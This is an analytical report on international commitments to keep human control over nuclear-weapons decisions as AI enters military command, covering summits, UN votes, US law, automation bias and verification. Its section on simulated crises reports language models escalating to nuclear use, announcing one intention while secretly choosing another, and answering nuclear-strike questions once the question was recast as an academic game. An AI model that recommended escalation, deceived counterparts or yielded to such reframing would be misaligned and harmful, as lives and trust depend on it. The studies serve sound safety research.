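The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states, including the United States, China, France and Britain, backed its "call to action". They agreed to work to ensure that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Israel attended but did not sign the call to action.

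The call to action contained no promise about nuclear weapons. The US State Department published its own declaration at the summit, with 12 proposals for all states. One repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. Another was that armed forces should be able to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told the summit that only prudence had prevented nuclear escalation in past decades, and asked what would happen with technology that decides faster than people can think. The best-known example of this is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. He later told the BBC that it took 23 minutes before he knew that nothing had happened.

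The final declaration, which the United States opened for other states to endorse in November 2023, no longer included the nuclear clause. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Her explanation leaves unclear which allies had doubts and what the doubts were. One possible difficulty is that most of the states invited to sign would have been promising to control weapons they do not have.

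By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. It still covers military AI in general, including safety and oversight by senior officials. Su and colleagues think many such measures could also help with nuclear forces, but that adapting them will not be straightforward.

### The summits of 2024 and 2026

The missing clause returned in September 2024, when the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 promise word for word. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, despite the concerns American allies had about the clause ten months earlier.

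Pakistan's support is the most interesting, because until then only three allied governments had made the promise. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint, and neither did India, Russia, Israel or North Korea.

Support then shrank at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final text. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries. Some delegates thought tension between the United States and its European allies had also made countries reluctant to sign.

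The American refusal did not cancel the 2024 endorsement, because the texts are separate. But it gives other governments a reason to doubt that the endorsement still reflects American policy.

### Biden and Xi in Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Afterwards both governments published the same commitment, saying the leaders had stressed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

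The Lima statement is narrower than the blueprint that China had declined to endorse two months earlier. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. A government could let AI identify an attack and recommend a response without clearly going against the statement, as long as a person then made the decision. The narrower wording may have made the statement easier for China to accept. China may also have preferred to deal directly with the United States rather than join a text that American allies had helped to write.

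Even so, the Lima statement is the most valuable of these promises, because the United States and China plan for the possibility of war with each other. Britain, France and the United States had little reason to fear one another's nuclear command systems. The Lima statement is also the only promise about human control of nuclear weapons that two rivals have published in matching words.

Neither government explained how it would carry out the promise, and Biden left office nine weeks later. Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it was not yet clear what the Trump administration would do with the promise.

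### The UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the resolution calls on governments to maintain human control and oversight of these systems, including those that contain AI. It calls on nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that explicitly affirm this. It also calls on governments to use the existing disarmament forums to develop confidence-building measures and a common understanding of the problem.

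The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, but they said they could not support a resolution that left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. AI might, for example, help analysts spot a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. The resolution also goes further than the 2022 promise. It applies to the whole command system instead of only to "critical" actions, and it asks governments to publish policies on a subject they prefer to keep secret.

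Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks from AI beyond command systems. It also objected that the text ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they publish about them.

Mennesson and Harjani see the opposition as a sign that nuclear-armed states expect even a non-binding resolution to influence what others demand of them. They may be right, but they also note that the vote followed a familiar division between states with nuclear weapons and those without. The nuclear-armed states might have opposed most texts that told them how to run their forces, so the vote is weak evidence of what they think about AI in particular.

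The resolution did put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly's disarmament committee for 2026, so countries without nuclear weapons have a regular chance to raise it.

A different committee took up AI in November 2026, when Russia proposed a resolution on governing it. Kommersant reported that the draft excludes military uses. Its co-sponsors included North Korea, Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for a vote in December.

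### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Xi visited President Trump in Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments announced a channel for handling incidents that involve AI and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet in November. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

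The two accounts match on the main steps but use different terms for AI. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Chinese official reports still use "artificial intelligence".

A bigger problem is that neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an AI fault caused an American warning system to misclassify a Chinese space launch as an attack, officials could treat this as an AI incident or as a military crisis. They would have only a few minutes to respond, so they would need to know in advance which line to use.

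If the two governments settle this, the channel could be useful even without limits on AI. Like a confidence-building measure, it would let either government quickly explain a fault in its military software, just as India needed to explain its accidental missile launch in 2022.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both statements.

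The first promise would cover every military decision made with AI, down to which target a drone should follow, while the second would apply only to starting a major operation. Bessent did not define "major". A nuclear strike would surely count, but a change in the alert level of nuclear forces might not.

The official Chinese account of the meeting contains neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report that the two countries agreed to this, and the remark does not mention armed forces or nuclear weapons. Xinhua published its account the day before Bessent spoke, so the omission is not a denial.

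Trump gave a third description on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. A day earlier, he had rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants rules only for the United States and China, but he did not say what the rules would be.

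Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, because it extends to conventional war. But its form is weaker, because both governments published the 2024 commitment, while the Shenzhen version comes from an interview with Bessent, an American minister who does not run the armed forces. Chinese officials could dispute his wording without contradicting anything they had published.

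Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. His assurance matters because each government has strong reasons to put AI to use faster than the other. A joint text, even one sentence long, would show whether they share the commitment.

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen that day, and he, Trump and Xi agreed to a four-point declaration, whose text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

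The three leaders set no timetable for this dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Still, Russia had argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI among themselves before the UN did, and the dialogue gives it a chance to do so, although without Britain and France.

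### What American law requires

The United States has put part of its promise into law. In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", and checks that orders come from the people entitled to give them.

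This is a modest example of hardening. The provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. It also covers less than the 2022 promise, because it protects human control over the steps that carry out a president's decision, but not over the information that leads to it. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a stricter bill that would have barred the government from spending money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

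In October 2024, the Biden administration went further and forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. But a later president can cancel this administrative rule without Congress's approval.

None of these measures keeps AI out of American nuclear forces. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs those forces, said that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it to analyse large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes him. This use of AI does not necessarily break the United States' promise, because people can check what the software finds, but the promise already has to work in a command that regularly uses AI.

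### The states that have promised least

Russia has accepted none of the promises on human control. In May 2024, the United States publicly urged Russia and China to match the Western promise, but only China has since done anything comparable. The Associated Press reported that Russian diplomats also resisted binding rules in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. This resistance and the draft resolution that leaves out military uses suggest that Russia wants to keep military AI out of large international forums, but they do not show that it plans to let machines decide on nuclear use.

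India's published nuclear doctrine of 2003 allows only its civilian political leaders, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, to authorise nuclear retaliation. This is a kind of human control, but the doctrine long predates modern AI and does not cover software that advises those leaders. India could probably accept the Lima wording without changing its doctrine.

Pakistan has gone further than India by endorsing the Seoul blueprint. Its complaint that the UN resolution was too narrow makes sense for a country with a smaller conventional force than its rival. Su and colleagues warn that AI could help conventional weapons find and hit mobile nuclear missile launchers, and a promise about who gives the launch order would not reduce that danger.

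Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and it would find it hard to promise human control over their use without abandoning that policy. It could accept a general rule for all weapons of mass destruction, or join other UN members in supporting a text, but it voted against resolution 80/23.

North Korea comes closest to promising the opposite. A law it adopted in September 2022 gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, sole command of its nuclear forces. But if an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. Officers could carry out the plan, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a machine would launch the missiles. The law may be meant mainly to deter an attempt to kill Kim. Still, it publicly commits North Korea to a strike that nobody would have to decide on at the time.

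### Does the promise make nuclear use more acceptable?

On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, its parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned against building AI into nuclear command systems. The treaty has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB.

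Supporters of abolition have reason to be wary of such appeals, because a promise that a person will decide on a nuclear strike can imply that the strike is acceptable if a person decides on it. People chose to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it "extremely doubtful" that any use of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war. Talk of human control, like talk of responsible ownership, may divert attention from whether any use could be lawful.

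The 2022 wording is open to this objection because it refers to "sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons, which presents their use as a matter for each government that owns them. The Lima statement does not contain that phrase, but it also assumes that there may be a decision to make about using them.

The objection justifies careful wording, but it is a poor reason to reject the promise. A launch caused by faulty software would be a disaster whether or not deterrence is justified. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons would be among its victims, and the treaty's parties evidently think they can demand human control without giving up abolition. A text could largely meet the objection by stating that human control does not make any use of nuclear weapons lawful. Nuclear-armed states might refuse to sign that statement. They would be more likely to accept one saying that the promise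 leaves existing legal obligations unchanged, which would at least stop them from presenting human control as permission to use nuclear weapons.

### What each state has accepted

The table shows which promises on human control each of the nine states has accepted, how it voted on resolution 80/23, and other facts relevant to its position. "Seoul" means the blueprint of September 2024, and "Lima" means the statement by Biden and Xi that November.

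| State | Promises accepted | Vote on 80/23 | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, Seoul, Lima | Against | Policy statement in the 2024 defence act; Bessent's account of Shenzhen |
| Britain | 2022 paper, Seoul | Against | Signed the 2026 summit text |
| France | 2022 paper, Seoul | Against | Signed the 2026 summit text |
| China | Lima | Abstained | Xi called in 2026 for AI to stay under human control |
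| Pakistan | Seoul | Abstained | Wants talks to cover risks beyond command systems |
| India | None | Abstained | Doctrine reserves nuclear decisions to civilian leaders |
| Russia | None | Against | Wants nuclear-armed states to discuss AI first |
| Israel | None | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | None | Against | 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if its command is under attack |

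## Which risks from AI does a promise of human control cover?

A promise that only people will decide to use nuclear weapons covers that decision, which is one step between the sensor and the launch order. Most of the risks from AI arise before it, when software shapes what a leader believes and which options the leader sees, or outside the command system.

### Where AI enters the chain

The table lists the steps in a nuclear decision, from the first warning to the launch order. The uses of AI listed for the last two steps are possible rather than known.

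| Step | What AI does or could do | Would a ban on machine launch decisions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch | No |
| Assessment | Combine sensors and intelligence to judge whether the launch is an attack | No |
| Options | Rank targets, draft responses and predict their results | No |
| Authorisation | Recommend a strike, or order one | Only if the machine gives the order |
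| Transmission | Choose routes for the order, or start the launch | Only if software can start a launch without a human order |

The 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States could cover every row of the table, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only authorisation.

An early mistake can pass through all the later steps. Suppose the warning software misclassifies a space launch as a missile attack. The assessment software then calculates where the missiles will land, and the planning software drafts a response. The president reads an account that is clear and consistent but wrong, and approves a strike. The government has still kept its promise of human control, because a person made the decision.

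AI could also influence nuclear decisions without anyone installing it in a nuclear system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the American forces and use AI to organise and analyse the data. One of the plan's five priorities is to link nuclear command to this network. A rule that covers only nuclear software might miss a program that the army bought to track tanks, even if its output could reach nuclear commanders through the network.

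### Approving, vetoing and judging

Human control can mean that nothing launches until a person approves it, or that the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. Specialists often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments have not agreed on what the terms mean. The difference matters most when communications fail, because a system that needs approval will then not launch, while one that proceeds unless vetoed still can.

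Neither arrangement guarantees that the person can judge whether the machine is right. That takes time, information from outside the machine and some idea of when the machine fails. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

Governments have discussed these conditions in more detail for conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, in which states say that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and should be able to limit its targets, change its mission and switch it off. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss degrees of human involvement at all. But the commander of its land-based nuclear missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision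 to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but he did not promise that it would stay that way.

What counts as human control also matters after launch. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, would reportedly steer itself. A person could approve its launch and then have no control over it as it crosses an ocean.

### An alarm that an officer cannot check

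Suppose a country in a crisis has warning software that catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10,000. One night the software reports a missile from a nearby submarine, ten minutes from impact. The report takes two minutes to reach the duty officer, and a launch order would need three minutes to take effect. That leaves five minutes for the officer to advise and the leader to decide.

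The officer knows that the software catches 99% of attacks and may conclude that this one is 99% certain. In fact the chance that it is real is only about 9%:

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Real attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them by about ten to one.

A ground radar could help. Suppose it detects 90% of real missiles and, when there is no missile, reports one 1% of the time. If the radar also reports a missile, the chance of a real attack rises to about 90%. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1%.

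This only works if the radar and the satellite software make their mistakes independently. If one AI program interprets both, the fault that produced the first report may also produce the second. The confirmation then adds nothing, and the chance is still 9%. The officer sees the same screen in both cases and can't find out in five minutes how the program reached its conclusion.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a right to approve a strike may do little good. The leader may approve one believing that an attack is almost certain. A right of veto would be worse, since a launch would follow if the leader hesitated for five minutes. The officer would be better off with the raw radar data, a telephone line to a station that does not use the program, or a policy that lets the leader wait.

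### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five. He also knew that the system was new and had not been tested much, so he did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, according to Messmer. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

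Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that humans should stay in control, suggests that having a human in the loop is not enough. An officer who followed the protocol and passed on the warning would also have been a human in the loop. Petrov did better because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the machine and was willing to break a rule.

An officer with a mature AI system might have less reason to doubt its warnings. If the software had been right every night for ten years, its record would be evidence against the officer's hunch. Petrov's decision is also a single case, so it cannot show how often other officers would have done the same.

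### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy deserves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

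Participants had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. After their first answer, most received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they said its source was well tested. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to answer correctly.

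Kahn and colleagues estimated, after adjusting for differences between the groups, that the public followed the AI's advice in about 18% of the trials where it was wrong, and the cadets in about 8%. The shares of all trials in which they followed wrong advice, 9% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, understate the problem because they include trials where the advice was right.

The opposite mistake was more common. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This mistake can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

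The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, and military training may explain part of it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested, so they paid attention to evidence of reliability. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine misses something and its operator does nothing because no alarm sounded.

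Identifying aircraft in a course survey is very different from responding to a nuclear alert. A warning officer may watch a reliable system for years before it makes one frightening mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from trusting automation too much when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Banning machines from making launch decisions would not address this problem, but training crews with deliberate false alarms might.

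### Language models in simulated crises

Hardly anyone proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war, but such models could summarise intelligence or draft the options a leader sees. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they choose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models that companies have since replaced. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns and chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time.

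Newer models escalated much further in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 crises. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

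Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical ones in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war.

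The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

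These results are less contradictory than they look, because each of Payne's games gave more chances for nuclear use. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the studies' design. Payne's players were trying to win a contest for territory against an opponent who was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

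Small changes in framing or language can also alter a model's answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one decision, in a game whose rules always made a nuclear launch the winning move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

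None of this shows how likely a real government would be to use nuclear weapons on a machine's advice. The simulations leave out most of what officials would do, such as calling an ally or asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their findings apply only to the model versions they tested. A military system with its own data and instructions might behave quite differently.

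Simulations can still reveal faults that a buyer should test for, and the most relevant one for decision support is inconsistency. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An aide who asked once would not know that the next answer might be different. A promise that the president decides would not prevent this, because it would affect the options before the president saw them.

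### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed states hide some of their weapons so that they can strike back after an attack. They put missiles on submarines and on trucks that move along roads and through forests. AI threatens to expose these weapons because it can search sonar recordings and satellite images much faster than people can.

Su and colleagues give several examples. Australia, Britain and the United States have tested AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that the United States should build mobile land-based missiles in case such technology exposes its submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia worried about American progress in tracking mobile launchers.

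These examples show that governments and their advisers are worried, not that anyone can reliably find a missile submarine today. But even before the technology works, a government that fears losing its weapons may build more of them, or prepare to launch them on warning that enemy missiles are on their way.

This fear could also weaken human control. A state that is confident its submarines will survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but a state that doubts this has only the minutes before impact to decide whether to launch. Promises about launch decisions don't limit AI that searches the sea for submarines, yet such AI can cut a leader's time to decide from hours to minutes, even if it is never connected to a nuclear command system.

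### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

During the war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for any leader to judge much, with or without AI.

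In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) cites this strike as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure by autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting. The evidence does not fully support that description. Su and colleagues say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but that does not mean AI chose the base. The danger came mainly from the target and the missiles' speed, and missiles with an older guidance system might have been just as dangerous.

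Ukraine's attacks on Russia raise a similar problem. Su and colleagues write that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. For the bombers, they cite a news report that Ukraine trained AI at an aviation museum before its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. They give no comparable evidence of AI's role in the radar strikes.

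Even so, the attacks show how a conventional war can damage nuclear warning systems. A country that loses a radar may suspect that someone is blinding it before a nuclear attack. It also loses the independent check that the officer in the example needed. Cheap drones that can recognise targets when their radio links are jammed would let more countries carry out such strikes.

A promise by nuclear-armed states to keep people in charge of using nuclear weapons would not bind Ukraine, which has none. It would not have prevented India's BrahMos attack either, because that attack was conventional and people had ordered it.

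### Could AI lower the risk?

Messmer argues that AI could make nuclear war less likely if it gave leaders better warning and more time. AI can recognise patterns faster and compare more data than people can. A system that checked one sensor against several others might have filtered out the 1983 false alarm, caused by sunlit clouds, before Petrov saw it.

In the earlier example, suppose better software cut false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The country would have a false alarm about once every 27 years instead of once every 2.7. The chance that a given alarm was real would rise from 9% to about 50%, so crews would have more reason to believe an alarm, even though about half would still be false.

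It would be hard to prove that the software had become this good, because years of operation without a crisis would provide little evidence of how it would perform in one. There have been few nuclear crises, so engineers also have little data to train it on. They could use peacetime data or simulations, but Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis might misread a nuclear one.

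Armed forces may also use the time AI saves to act faster. Kimball notes that the Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage", and Su and colleagues point out that launching on warning requires highly effective warning systems. Better detection could therefore encourage a government to adopt a launch-on-warning policy. AI would give a leader more time only if the government chose to use the extra minutes to check the warning.

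AI that helps analysts reject false alarms could make everyone safer, so a ban on all AI in nuclear command would give up that benefit.

### Is the narrow promise still worth having?

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Some experts cited by Su and colleagues think that without benchmarks it offers little more than an illusion of safety. This false sense of safety would be dangerous if governments treated the promise of human control as a solution and stopped testing their warning software.

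But a government might one day want the kind of automated nuclear system that the promise rules out. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system backs it, because people then have less power to hold back. A weak state that feared a surprise attack could find this attractive. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation is already based on similar reasoning, whether or not machines would carry out the retaliation.

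The promise is also easy to make now. Su and colleagues write that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation, so no government would have to dismantle one. If a state built such a system and came to depend on it, its rivals might feel they needed one too.

A narrow rule is also easier to agree on. Warning systems have used computers for decades, and governments might never agree on which programs count as AI or inform a decision. A rule that no machine may order a nuclear strike is much simpler to state. It leaves most of the dangers described here in place, but it keeps a person in the chain who can refuse. Petrov's doubts would have made no difference if the system had been able to launch without him.

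## Could anyone check whether an AI promise was being kept?

Nobody outside a government could reliably check whether it was keeping a promise about AI in its nuclear command system. When a country tests a long-range missile, satellites can detect the heat from the engine, which burns for several minutes, and radars can follow the missile for much of its flight. But if technicians replace the program that interprets warning data, the building and its antennas look the same. The technicians could also restore the old program before an inspector arrived.

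Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

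### Inspections that help an attacker

Governments could let inspectors examine the software, but they have good reason to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that under an agreement each side must be open enough for the other to detect cheating, but that what inspectors learn may also help their own government fight a war. If proving compliance requires more openness than a state can safely allow, there will be no agreement, even if both sides would be better off with one.

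Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. By contrast, limits on battleships were easier to agree on in the 1920s because spies could check them without inspections.

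In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing else of military value. That condition would be harder to meet at a nuclear command centre than almost anywhere else. An inspector who confirmed that a person approves every launch might also learn where the orders come from, how they travel and how long they take, which an enemy would need to know to block those orders.

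### Technologies that look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two versions look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

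| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would learn military ones. When the United States considered a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s, however, it concluded that verifying one would require inspections,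 which would expose too much about its other uses of space.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to control as spacecraft and cyber weapons, and call the challenges "insurmountable". Their view is convincing for military AI in general, but some steps in the chain from sensor to launch order are harder to control than others.

Early-warning systems have both problems. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that these systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. A new AI program might therefore replace an older one without any visible change. Inspectors would need the program's code and test data to find out what it did, but they would then also learn which signals the system ignores, and their government could design a missile or decoy to exploit that.

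A promise about decision support would probably be harder to check. A language model has many other uses, so finding one wouldn't show that it was being used for decision support. Inspectors would have to see the questions people asked it, which might include target lists and war plans.

Launch authorisation is the most promising of the three. It happens in few places, and a government could make it depend on something physical, such as a key that a person must turn. An inspector could then check, without reading any code, that no cable bypassed the key. But the inspection would mean admitting a foreigner to one of the most secret rooms in the country. It would also show only that a person had to act, not that the person had time to think.

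### Doctrine and test standards

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to obtain. Parliaments and a government's own officers can use it to hold the government to its word, but it does not show which software is running. Its wording can also mislead, because China and the United States could sign the same sentence and promise different things. Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for watching, planning and directing forces.

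Doctrine also goes out of date. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop. The Air & Space Forces Association's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators he did not plan another formal review and called the first Trump administration's declared policy "very good". That policy dates from 2018, before any of the joint promises about AI. The law of December 2024 still supports human control, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon still considers itself bound by the broader wording of 2022.

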